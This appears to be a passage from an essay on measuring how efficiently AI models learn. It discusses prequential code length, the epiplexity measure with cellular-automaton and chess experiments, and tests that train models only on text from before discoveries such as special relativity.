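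Ordinary compression scores measure what a model has already learned. For example, Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* compares base models on material such as code, scientific papers and news. Lower is better, and Gemma 4 31B averages 6.291 while the slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averages 6.522. The scores don't measure how much data either model needed to reach its average.

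A prequential code, in which a model predicts each piece of data before learning from it, can measure learning as it happens. A tester could give several models the same unfamiliar material, such as texts in an invented language, and add up the bits each one needs to encode it. A model that learns the grammar quickly would need fewer bits for the remaining texts.

Prior knowledge complicates the comparison. Suppose model A starts at 2 bits per character and never improves, while model B starts at 4 bits and drops to 1 after 100,000 characters. B's total stays higher than A's until about 300,000 characters. A single total would therefore favor A's head start on a short test and B's learning on a long one, so the tester should publish the whole curve of bits per character over the course of the test.

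Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use such curves to separate what a model can learn from data from what remains unpredictable. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises:

length of P + expected value of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data X, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find in the data. The other term measures what still looks random to that observer. For a neural network, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity roughly from the area between the loss curve and the final loss. There is almost no area for random data, because the loss never falls, and little for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

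They illustrate this with rows of 64 black or white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's colour based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A language model is given the starting row and has to predict the row after 48 steps. It learns to do so almost immediately under rule 15 but makes no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, it keeps improving slowly, so only the rule 54 data has high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are almost equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores computing time, hardly distinguishes them.

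A chess experiment shows why a lower loss isn't always better. Finzi and colleagues trained models on game records that listed the moves either before or after the final position. Records that began with the final position were harder to predict, but the models extracted more structure from them. Working backwards from a position seems to require a better grasp of the board than following the moves forwards. Finzi and colleagues also report that reordering data can improve performance on unfamiliar tasks even when it raises the training loss.

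Epiplexity describes data for a given amount of computation, and it shouldn't be used to score learners. The two models from earlier both drop from 4 bits per character to 1, one after a million characters and the other after 100 million. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is 3 million bits for the fast learner and 300 million for the slow one, so the slow learner would appear to have absorbed 100 times as much, though both end up predicting equally well. Total code length correctly ranks the fast learner higher. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular new task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it.

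*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adapts the idea to agents. It proposes measuring how much information an agent's internal state gains about the hidden structure of its environment during an episode of learning, then dividing that by the energy used. If a maze has 1,024 equally likely layouts, an agent that works out which one it is in gains 10 bits. Outside artificial environments, nobody can list all the possible structures, so the paper suggests reporting improvements in compression instead.

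Both kinds of measurement come closer to Chollet's definition than a finished model's loss does, but they still measure only what a system has learned about its data or surroundings. An agent with a complete map of the maze may still be unable to plan a route through it. Testers would also need to vary the material, since SeqCoder shows how well a developer can prepare a narrow model for one family of artificial patterns.

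### Training on text from before a discovery

Another proposal is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Text up to 1904, for instance, covers the experiments that puzzled physicists but not special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The testers would know that the problem has a good answer and that people found it with the evidence then available.

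Epoch's Erdős test is a forward-looking version, because nobody had solved its problems when the models tried them. Using past questions that have since been answered would allow similar tests in physics, biology or history, where it may take decades to confirm the right answer to an open question.

The hardest part is keeping later knowledge out of the training data. A scan of an 1890 book may have a modern introduction, and a website may give the wrong date for a document. Testers could look for leaks by checking whether the model recognises later names and events. Much less text exists from before 1905 than today's models train on, so a historical model would probably be weaker in every respect. We could then learn little about current models from its failure, though success would be impressive.

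The question can also reveal too much of the answer. Asking a model to reconcile the laws of electromagnetism with the principle that motion is relative tells it which two ideas to combine, and choosing them was part of Einstein's achievement. Testers could measure this kind of help with the message-length approach that Qin and Zhang use for models with tools. If a tester picks each hint from a fixed list of eight, each hint counts as three bits. A model that needs five hints has received 15 bits of help, and one that needs 20 has received 60. This would also give partial credit to models that don't find the answer alone.

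Testers would also have to count a model's wrong theories. In the nineteenth century, astronomers explained the oddities in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. The idea was new and plausible, and the same kind of reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846. A model trained on text from before 1915 might well propose Vulcan too. If it produced a hundred theories, including Vulcan and something like general relativity, it would deserve much less credit than a model that could also identify which observations would decide between them.
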